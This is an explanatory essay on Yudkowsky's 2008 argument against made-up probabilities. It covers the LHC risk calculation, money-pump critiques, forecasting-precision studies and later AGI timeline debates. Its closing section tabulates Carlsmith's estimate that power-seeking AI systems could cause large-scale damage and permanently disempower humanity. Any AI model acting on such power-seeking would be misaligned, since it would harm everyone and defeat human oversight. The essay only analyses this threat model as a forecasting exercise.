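# Yudkowsky's "When (Not) To Use Probabilities" and the dispute over made-up numbers

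## The 2008 collider argument and Yudkowsky's objection to its numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. His blog essays of the late 2000s helped found the rationalist community, a loose movement around the website LessWrong whose members try to think better by taking probability theory seriously. On 23 July 2008 he published *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, a short essay whose advice he expected to surprise readers. He wrote that people who have only a gut feeling about a question should usually leave it that way, because turning it into a number and calculating with it makes their answer seem more authoritative and may well make it less accurate.

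The essay is still worth debating because many rationalists do the opposite of what it advises, attaching percentages to almost everything, including the survival of humanity. Critics keep asking where these percentages come from. In his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that he keeps having the same argument over whether one-off events, such as AI destroying humanity this century, can have probabilities at all.

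Several terms recur in this dispute. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1. A made-up number is a probability that someone produces by feel, without data, a model or a calculation. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the claims they give 70% come true. The Brier score measures forecast error. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions vary. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall but that a person with inconsistent credences would accept. For example, someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60%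 to no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather.

### The calculation

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a four-day conference on disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. The Oxford Martin School's event notice, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), lists nuclear terrorism, supernovae and pandemics among the topics. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, the most energetic particle collider ever built. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or a clump of so-called strange matter, that would consume the Earth. Physicists had written papers explaining why this could not happen.

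By Yudkowsky's account, one speaker asked how likely those papers were to be wrong. The speaker put the chance of an error in the theory, the model or the calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more. The speaker also estimated that, if there was such an error, the collider had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of at least one in a million, and the speaker concluded that CERN should not switch the machine on.

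Yudkowsky does not name the speaker. His description fits Toby Ord's lecture *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Oxford recorded at the conference and which dealt with the collider. Ord, a philosopher, wrote the argument up that October with two colleagues. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain it, a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Readers want the probability of catastrophe, full stop. With X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound", the two are related like this:

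P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product covers the case in which the report is right, and the second the case in which it is flawed. Suppose an imaginary report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then P(X) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, which is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, the expected toll rises from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500. Nearly all of the new total comes from the second product, so if the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

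Ord and colleagues had evidence for only one of the two inputs of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw, and it came from retractions. An earlier study of a large database of biomedical papers had found that journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. Some papers with serious errors are never retracted, so this estimate is something like a floor for the share of papers that are seriously flawed. However, Ord and colleagues allow that physics may be less prone to error than biomedicine.

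They also cited the safety argument for an older American collider, the RHIC, which put one risk below 2 in a billion per year through a chain of around 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw. It used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that observers only ever find themselves on planets that have survived. The RHIC ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss flaws in arguments of this kind. It also shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, and the other input depends on how often that happens.

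Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the other input, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The table shows a sensitivity test, which recalculates the result with other plausible inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. It keeps the report's one-in-a-billion figure and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and varies only the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

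| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion | about 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Anyone who picks a row has more or less picked the answer.

Ord and colleagues are more careful about the collider itself than the speaker in Yudkowsky's account. They work backwards from the number of expected deaths society will tolerate. If that number is at most 1,000, and the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They call these figures illustrative, and ask whoever wants to run the machine for an argument that the true value is that low. They are using the number to set out how much the collider's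 defenders would have to show, so it does not have to express anybody's belief.

The argument also works without made-up numbers. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog apparently by Ord (commenters call the author Toby), points out that physicists in the 1880s would have seen no chance of an experiment curving space and time. The official odds for the collider depend on current theory being correct. The post concludes that the real chance of disaster is "impossible to calculate precisely" but higher than those odds. Yudkowsky objected to the numbers, and wrote that he would have had no quarrel with the epistemology of an argument in this form.

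### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky accepts probability theory and calls himself a Bayesian, meaning that he treats probabilities as degrees of belief and holds that there is one correct way to revise them on new evidence. He thinks the laws of probability bind every reasoner, as physics binds every engineer, even when nobody can do the calculations.

Yudkowsky's first example of a calculation nobody can do was a poor one. He tied the difficulty to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Years later, in a comment on the LessWrong essay *What makes a probability question "well-defined"? (Part II)*, he called this "a strange thing for my past self to say" and wrote that the matter had nothing to do with P and NP. The obstacle is worse than that, because an exact update needs the likelihood of the evidence under every hypothesis,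 and if every computable world counts as a hypothesis, no computer can finish the calculation. His larger point still holds, and the essay he was commenting on illustrates it with a helpful comparison: a person's knowledge may imply some best estimate, but extracting it is like trying to read a probability off a scan of one's own brain.

His next example is catching a ball. A fielder who tries to write down a probability for each landing spot, and to update it at every glance, will drop the catch. The brain has its own machinery for uncertainty, which does not use words or percentages. Yudkowsky accepts that the fielder may well be inconsistent. Given many choices like one between $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square and $10,000 if a die comes up six, the fielder may expose himself to a Dutch book. But a professional baseball player needs the catch more than he needs coherent betting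 odds. Consistency also does not prove accuracy, since two maps can agree with each other and both be wrong about the territory.

The analogy is weakest where Yudkowsky most needs it, in supporting a wordless sense of the danger. A fielder has caught thousands of balls and finds out within seconds whether he misjudged one. Nobody has had that kind of practice with machines that might destroy the world, so there is little reason to think anyone's wordless sense of the danger is reliable. The analogy does support the narrower claim that putting a number on an untrained feeling does not make it more reliable.

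This leads to the rule that people quote, "Numbers should come from numbers." If the procedure that produced a probability was not numerical, the result should not look numerical either. Yudkowsky concedes that putting figures on one's feelings can expose contradictions, including the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating "A and B" as likelier than A alone. Commenters such as the economist Robin Hanson gave this benefit more weight than he did. Yudkowsky also says that almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling, because people are terrible statisticians, but he objects to numbers that have no such basis. Someone who translates a feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect to be wrong once in a thousand such statements, because human brains are not that well calibrated.

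Yudkowsky makes three complaints about the collider figures. The first is that they give shaky reasoning unearned authority. The second is that they focus attention on one machine, so nobody asks what would follow from applying the same reasoning everywhere. The third is that they imply another physics paper could change the decision by lowering the probabilities, when in his view the speaker's doubt would apply equally to any paper.

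By Yudkowsky's own rule, his first complaint applies to only half of the calculation. Ord and colleagues took the chance of a flaw from retraction rates, which are rough and come from another field, but it still has some claim to be a probability. The chance of disaster given a flaw is a guess, so multiplying the two gives another guess, and a reader can't tell that from the figure "one in a million" alone.

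Ord's co-author Anders Sandberg held a similar view to Yudkowsky's. In his conference report, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), posted the day after Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that probability "is hard to do right" and that simply asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and a confusion of probability with concern. Even so, the organisers had informally surveyed the participants, asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote up the survey in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

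### A rule for all of physics

Yudkowsky wanted to debate a general rule rather than the collider alone, asking whether society should ban physics experiments whenever it cannot be absolutely certain of the arguments that they are safe. He thought the general question makes people remember more history and consider more of the consequences.

He tried it himself in a companion post, *Should We Ban Physics?*. Someone at the conference had proposed a policy that, in his reading, would forbid every experiment that creates a new physical situation. A scientist could weigh a rock but not purify radium. Such a policy might have saved Marie Curie, who died of an illness caused by her radioactive materials. It would also have prevented radiation therapy, which has saved many more people, and in the end humanity would have lost physics as a whole. The proposer denied that the policy went so far.

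This does bring in consequences that the collider calculation leaves out, but it does not settle the matter, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. He goes on to make the strongest case he can for a ban. He asks whether, across all possible universes and laws of physics, more intelligent species survive if they experiment freely or if they wait until they are clever enough to make no mistakes. He finds the answer unclear. The historical record cannot supply it either, because no species has a record of the experiment that destroyed it. The same problem undermined the RHIC argument, and it affects reasoning from general rules because the frequencies used in that reasoning come only from survivors.

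In *Better safe than sorry*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly demanded that CERN run the collider at once, in case only knowledge from it could save the Earth from a stray wormhole. He made the serious point in the comments that the chance of destruction with the collider should be compared with the chance without it. He thought both were above zero and that nobody could calculate either, or even say which was larger. He called it "premature Bayesianism" to demand a probability for one unlikely event while silently giving zero to all the others that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues accept this symmetry for trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, where no plausible mechanism leads to disaster and the imaginary risks on each side cancel. They treat the collider differently because it did have such mechanisms, at least on paper.

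### Whether another paper could help

The authors seemed to suggest that CERN could go ahead after a bit more analysis, which Yudkowsky called disingenuous. He wrote that once someone has argued that the analysis might be wrong, and that nobody knows what would happen if it were, no physics paper can ever remove the doubt. He predicted that the authors would have produced the same numbers whatever physicists had published before, and gave this prediction a probability of 75%, presumably as a joke at his own expense.

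Ord and colleagues reply that the doubt never disappears but can shrink. If a second argument for safety is independent of the first, both have to fail before the unknown danger matters. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would both fail one time in a million. Their real example is a 2008 safety paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose argument has three layers. Black holes from the collider should decay almost at once. If they do not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes of the same kind without doing harm. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or cosmic rays would long ago have made others that consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

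Ord and colleagues are right on the logic, because a risk that can never reach zero can still fall, and if it falls far enough it may be worth running. Still, their own paper gives Yudkowsky's suspicion some support. After praising the three layers, they grant "for the sake of argument" a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, compared with 1 in 1,000 in their earlier example. They do not derive the lower figure from the layers, and could hardly have done so, because the layers share background physics and nobody knows how independent they are. New evidence can change the number in their framework, but they again have to judge by feel how much.

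### The doomsday lottery

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky admits to an inconsistency. A lottery device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did, which suggests that he put the chance of a collider disaster well under one in a million. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests that he put the chance above one in a million.

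A pseudonymous commenter showed that this would turn him into a money pump, someone whose circular preferences lead him to pay for a series of trades that returns him to where he started. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a scholarly treatment from Cambridge, gives the example of a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean who takes a bribe for each exchange can leave her with her original contract and $60 less.

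The commenter's version starts from a million statements in which Yudkowsky has equal confidence, one of them about the collider. Someone will draw a statement at random and destroy the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of the million to be false, so he would rather face the lottery device. The commenter then changes what happens if the draw lands on number 500,000, the collider statement. In that case the Earth is destroyed only if the collider would have destroyed it, and on any other number the lottery device runs as before. Yudkowsky should welcome this change, since he fears the collider less than the lottery device. The commenter makes the same swap for number 499,999, using another of the equally secure statements, and then for every other number. Yudkowsky should see each swap as an improvement, yet after the last one he faces the random draw he rejected at the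 start.

In a follow-up post that September, Yudkowsky accepted the charge and pointed out another oddity. If a working collider would kill everyone, the only surviving observers would be those who had seen it break down, so a long run of breakdowns might be a sign of danger. He asked how many it would take to worry him. If each breakdown had a 50% chance of happening for ordinary reasons, he thought he would feel a strong urge to bet on another after 20 in a row. The chance of 20 in a row is about one in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so some part of him seemed to hold the credence he had called too high.

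In *Advancing Certainty*, the LessWrong writer komponisto questioned the test of a million statements, arguing that it makes people imagine an exhausted person talking for months, who would of course make mistakes. Komponisto argued that a probability should reflect the strength of the evidence, and that the chance that one's model is wrong needs reasons like any other belief. Pointing out that Lord Kelvin was confident and mistaken is not enough, because later scientists know what he got wrong and can avoid it. This demand for reasons is fair, and it also applies to the first input of the collider calculation. The RHIC case partly meets it, because the experts were modern and the flaw was new.

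Yudkowsky did not resolve the inconsistency. The money pump proves that at least one of his two attitudes is mistaken, but it doesn't show which one. Picking a number and forcing his other judgments to fit it could make him more consistent without making him more accurate, and he wrote that he would change his mind only when he could see a gain in accuracy. In the meantime he had to act on one attitude or the other, and he followed his gut feeling. In September he still held that stopping the collider was not worth money, time or political effort that could go instead to the dangers of superhuman intelligence and nanotechnology.

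## The defence of made-up numbers and the evidence from forecasting

Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's rule in the comments under the 2008 post. He wrote that most reasoning about social matters does not start from figures, so the rule would stop him from putting numbers on most of what he thinks about. He advised making up a number and revising it at the slightest sign that it doesn't fit one's other numbers, because this helps people find their own errors. The main danger he saw was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the starting figure.

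Another commenter thought this danger counted against Hanson's advice. If people can't overcome anchoring, they should avoid giving themselves an anchor, and knowing about a bias does little to remove it. Hanson's method also works only when a new number can be checked against others. A manager who gives each of five rival bidders a 40% chance of winning the same contract can see the mistake, because the chances add up to 200%. There is very little to check a single estimate of the chance that the world will end against.

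A different reader defended the collider calculation. People have a gut feeling about whether the safety papers contain a mistake, another about what would happen if they did, and a third about the overall danger. Brains are bad at multiplication, so the third feeling probably won't equal the product of the first two, and it will probably be too high. Someone might put the first two at 10% each and the third at 5%, when the product is 1%. This reader would rather guess the parts and multiply them than guess the result. Splitting up a question can also mislead people. Someone else in the thread observed that an event seems more likely once people have listed all the ways it could happen.

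One commenter defended even the 75% that Yudkowsky attached to his suspicion of the speakers. The commenter took the figure as a joke but still found it informative, having assumed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly. Readers can use a made-up number to judge how sure the writer is, even when they learn little about the world from it. The same commenter used rough odds to choose between two routes through heavy traffic, but trusted them much less for very small probabilities, where people have little experience.

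### The mammogram and the collider

Scott Alexander developed the case for guessing in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He describes a student in a probability class who refused to put any number on the chance of a computer breaking down within a month. Alexander replies that people given a made-up 5% still learn that breakdowns are unlikely, which is better than being told nothing even if the true figure is 20%. He admits that this argument works only against someone who offers no information at all. The serious alternative to a made-up number is intuition, so he needs an example where intuition does worse.

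Alexander's strongest case is the mammogram problem. Suppose 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of the women without cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 others, about 950 also test positive. A woman with a positive result has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or 7.8%. Alexander writes that most doctors feel the answer should be about 80%.

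Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and has to guess. A guess of 0.3% gives her an answer of 2.4%, a guess of 3% gives 20%, and even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%. To reach the intuitive answer of 80%, she would have to believe that about a third of the women had cancer.

The doctors' 80% is also a made-up number, but a doctor who guesses an input and then calculates does much better than one who guesses the answer. In another of Alexander's examples, people also guessed an answer without calculating. They would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 in an experiment. They could easily name a sum, but they didn't multiply by the number of birds. Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since the error rates of a mammogram come from data.

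The collider calculation also combines some evidence with a guess. The table applies the same sensitivity test to both calculations. For the collider, it fixes the chance of a flawed safety case at 1 in 1,000 and counts only the deaths that a flaw would cause.

| Calculation | What has to be guessed | Range of guesses | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | Share of women with cancer | 0.3% to 3% | 2.4% to 20% chance of cancer |
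| Collider | Chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | 0.065 to 65,000 expected deaths |

The mammogram formula is almost as sensitive to a bad guess as the collider formula. A tenfold change in the guess changes the answer about eightfold for the mammogram and tenfold for the collider. The cases differ mainly in how much the guesser knows. A doctor knows that most women do not have breast cancer at any given time, and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a collider would do if the physics were wrong, so an honest range of guesses spans a factor of a million.

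The range also matters more to the decision about the collider than to the one about cancer. Whether the chance of cancer is 2.4% or 20%, the woman probably doesn't have it but needs another test. For the collider, 0.065 expected deaths is below the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration, and 65,000 is above it. The doctors' intuition can also be checked against statistics, which show that it is about ten times too high. Nobody knows how wrong a gut feeling about the collider is, so nobody can tell whether the calculation improves on it.

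In the comments under his essay, Alexander gives a rule that separates the two cases fairly well. He recommends making up numbers when one suspects that intuition is wrong by so many orders of magnitude that the error would dwarf any error in the guesses. He makes an exception for problems like Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify paying them. A person who trusts the arithmetic there could end up giving everything to a cult, a mistake that intuition is good at preventing. He therefore wants to consult both the calculation and the gut feeling, treating the calculation as a second opinion.

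Alexander made two more concessions to his commenters. James Goulding had pointed out that listeners can tell from "a fairly small chance" that the speaker hasn't looked into the matter, whereas "a 0.05 probability" sounds like something from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers as made up. He also agreed that a sensitivity test is better than none, perhaps with a caveat from jimrandomh, who worried that making the test compulsory would put people off using numbers at all. Jimrandomh preferred a warning to distrust any surprising conclusion that rests on a probability below 1 in 10,000. Someone could easily miss that warning with the collider argument, because each of its inputs is 1 in 1,000 and only their product, 1 in a million, is below that threshold.

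Another commenter preferred to run such calculations backwards. Someone offered an extended warranty can work out how likely a breakdown would have to be for the warranty to be worth its price, then ask whether the real chance is clearly higher or lower. This is easier than inventing a probability, and it lets people admit that they can't tell. Ord and colleagues did much the same when they worked back from a tolerable number of deaths. The commenter added that a buyer can often skip the arithmetic, since the manufacturer knows the breakdown rate and wouldn't sell the warranty at a loss.

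### Formulas with arbitrary weights

Psychologists had evidence for crude formulas long before Alexander's essay. The best-known source is Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. A proper model uses the weights that best fit past cases, while an improper one gets its weights some other way, most simply by making them all equal. Dawes reviewed research in which proper models beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, and presented evidence that improper models beat it too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), goes further, writing that equal weights are likely to predict new cases just as accurately as weights fitted to an earlier sample.

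One of Dawes's examples is a rule that predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. According to Harford's (2026) retelling in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, all 12 unhappy couples in a colleague's data argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. The rule therefore correctly classified 40 of the 42 couples. The sample is tiny, although Harford writes that later small studies had similar results.

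This is good evidence for made-up weights, but the couples counted the inputs rather than making them up, and the researchers could check the rule against known cases. The collider calculation has nothing comparable to count.

### What rounding does to a forecast

Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing made-up numbers, because most of their questions have no obvious formula. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the results to test whether people's percentages contain more information than a few broad categories would. It covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

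They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. If the extra detail in the original percentages were noise, rounding would not increase the error. The table shows the median increase in error across questions. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters in each year of the tournament.

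| Forecasters | Seven categories from official US guidelines | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Friedman, Baker and colleagues conclude that vague language loses information, and the loss is clear when forecasts are rounded to two or three categories. Their case for exact percentages over seven well-defined phrases is much weaker, because most forecasters lost only about 1%. Superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were small. If someone gives 99% to an event that happens, the Brier score is 0.0001, and rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to about 0.028, which is about 280 times as much.

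Forecasters' ability to use fine distinctions in probability did not depend on their education or their score on a numeracy test. It was correlated with practice and general forecasting skill, and people the organisers randomly assigned to an hour of training or to a team also did better. This undercuts the idea that only mathematical people can give useful percentages.

The probabilities that matter for the collider are very small, and the results for such probabilities are mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large on very rare events. In the published figures, this is true of superforecasters. Among forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven equal categories raised the average error by 3.4% but lowered the median error by 0.5%.

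Even these "extreme" forecasts range from 0% to 14%, and Brier scores barely differ between probabilities much smaller than that. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 and one who said one in a million get scores that differ by about 0.000001. It would take many thousands of such questions to tell which forecaster was better.

The tournament questions were also short-range, because the organisers needed answers while the study was running. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. Many of the questions had precedents, and a forecaster asked about a North Korean nuclear test, for example, can start from earlier tests. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the old objection that unique events can't have probabilities, and the reply that every event is unique in some way, so any estimate depends on the choice of reference class.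 A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the chance of a new one. For the first disaster of its kind, forecasters have to guess which reference class to use.

### Numbers against words

Another limit of the rounding study is that everyone in it answered in percentages. Friedman and colleagues rounded the answers afterwards, so they could not tell whether having to give a number changes how people think. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, with experiments on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

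Their first experiment bears on Yudkowsky's complaint that numbers give a guess unearned authority. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, with the odds given either in words ("likely") or in figures ("65 percent"). Those who saw figures were more cautious, whereas they would be expected to be readier to act if numbers lent a guess false authority. On a seven-point scale, average support for the operation in the online group was 0.45 points lower with figures than with words. In one group of 199 officials, average support was 4.52 with figures and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting for more information was 4.11 with figures and 3.14 with words. Among the other 208 officials, support was also lower with figures, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

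This counts against the complaint, but less than it first appears to. In the hostage story, both versions told readers that the estimates were subjective and rested on incomplete information. Alexander asks for that label, so the experiment can't show what happens when a writer leaves it off. Readers of the numerical version may also have become more cautious simply because the risk looked larger. The researchers translated "unlikely", their word for the chance of harming civilians, as 35%, while an earlier literature survey they cite found that people usually take the word to mean about 16%.

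The second experiment is the most direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that turning a feeling into a number can make it less accurate. Participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Half the participants answered in percentages, and the other half chose among seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two groups, the researchers converted all the answers to the same seven values. The Brier scores of the group using percentages were worse than those of the group using phrases, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants. Other ways of interpreting the phrases shrank the gap, in one case to 6% and 4%, but did not remove it.

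People who answered in percentages were less accurate because they were overconfident, giving more answers near 0% and 100%. The worst judges accounted for most of the loss of accuracy, and among people who scored better than the median the difference was too small to rule out chance. Yudkowsky's warning therefore has some experimental support, mainly for people who are bad at the task. This is compatible with the rounding study, because asking for a percentage can push people towards the extremes even if good forecasters' percentages contain detail that a coarser scale would lose.

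However, using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. About 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Officials who answered in words also did badly, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The officials answered the survey quickly, with no time for research, so their answers are good evidence about made-up numbers, which also come from gut feelings, but weaker evidence about finished intelligence reports.

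Friedman also found an inconsistency of the sort Hanson had in mind. He asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, because people lean towards whichever claim they are asked about. Anyone who writes down both numbers can spot this mistake, which would be much harder to notice in two vague impressions.

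Brief feedback improved officials' accuracy. Friedman had a random group spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen the feedback. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. He advises officials to treat things they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and things they think unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%.

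That advice suits his survey, in which even the statements officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Applying it to the collider would put the chance of destroying the Earth near 40%. Determining the size of the correction requires a record of how similar judgments turned out, and there is no such record for the collider.

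## Yudkowsky's own numbers and refusals on AI since 2021

In December 2021 Yudkowsky applied his 2008 advice to predicting when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue with people who had tried to calculate the date. When one of them accuses him of expecting AGI unusually soon, he replies that naming particular years is harmful. He has not tried to turn his intuitions into probabilities, "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He also worries that voicing his feelings about dates would be bad for other people's mental health. He admits, though, that his behaviour implies a median date well before 2050.

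### A date calculated from numbers

His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain, how many examples it would need in training, and how much computation the training would take. She then projected when cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make that training affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050, with a wide range around it.

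Cotra calculated her number from other numbers, as Yudkowsky's 2008 rule requires. In 2008 he also wrote that almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. Yet in 2021 he kept his own vague feeling and told readers to throw Cotra's calculation away so that it could not influence them.

Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on the available computing power, researchers' knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. The brain shows how much computing power evolution's design needed, but engineers will use a different design. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same mistake in 1988, when he forecast the growth of computing power almost exactly but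 expected AGI in about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that adding alternative calculations and wider ranges could not fix an estimate of the wrong quantity, and would only make readers trust it more.

This partly reconciles the two essays, because figures help only if they bear on the question. But it adds a large condition to the 2008 remark. Someone has to judge whether the figures are relevant, and on a question like this they must rely largely on intuition, which the figures were meant to improve on.

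Yudkowsky gives his opponents some good replies. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks where else a Bayesian could get a probability distribution. Yudkowsky answers that any probabilities here will be intuitive and that nobody should expect them to be very good. This is candid, but it gives no reason to prefer his intuition to Cotra's calculation. The character also points out that Yudkowsky has called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates the two claims, saying that the calculation reveals very little and that he separately believes AGI will come sooner.

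Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report again years later, in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. One person replied that Cotra had never told anyone to be confident that AI would not arrive before 2040, and that readers had mostly treated her report as one piece of evidence among several. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so Yudkowsky's guess that 2050 was too late looks good. This progress is weaker evidence against Cotra's method, because a wide distribution with a median of 2050 also assigns some probability to much earlier dates.

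### The multiple-stage fallacy

In the same comment Yudkowsky attacked an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they split an event into many steps that must all happen, give each a moderate probability and multiply. Ten steps at 70% each give less than 3%, and a sceptic who wants a lower answer can list more steps.

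His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assigning him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains that the probability of each stage has to assume that Trump survived all the earlier ones. If Trump were still winning in March, a forecaster would have learned that he had underestimated Trump, so he should raise the probabilities of the later stages. People rarely adjust enough for a surprise they are only imagining.

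A fear of overconfidence makes this worse. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks this into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. People who have read studies on overconfidence might hesitate to accept the 90%, but anyone who refuses to use such high figures can push the probability of almost anything towards zero by splitting it into enough stages.

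Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will destroy humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) by 2070. The table gives his inputs and a sensitivity test that changes the first five inputs by 15 percentage points.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | 15 points lower | Carlsmith's input | 15 points higher |
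|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 25% | 40% | 55% |
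| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **about 1%** | **about 5%** | **about 17%** |

An error of fifteen points is modest for a guess about the coming decades, but it can more than triple the answer or cut it to a fifth. Carlsmith's own sensitivity test produced estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He called his figures unstable and wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

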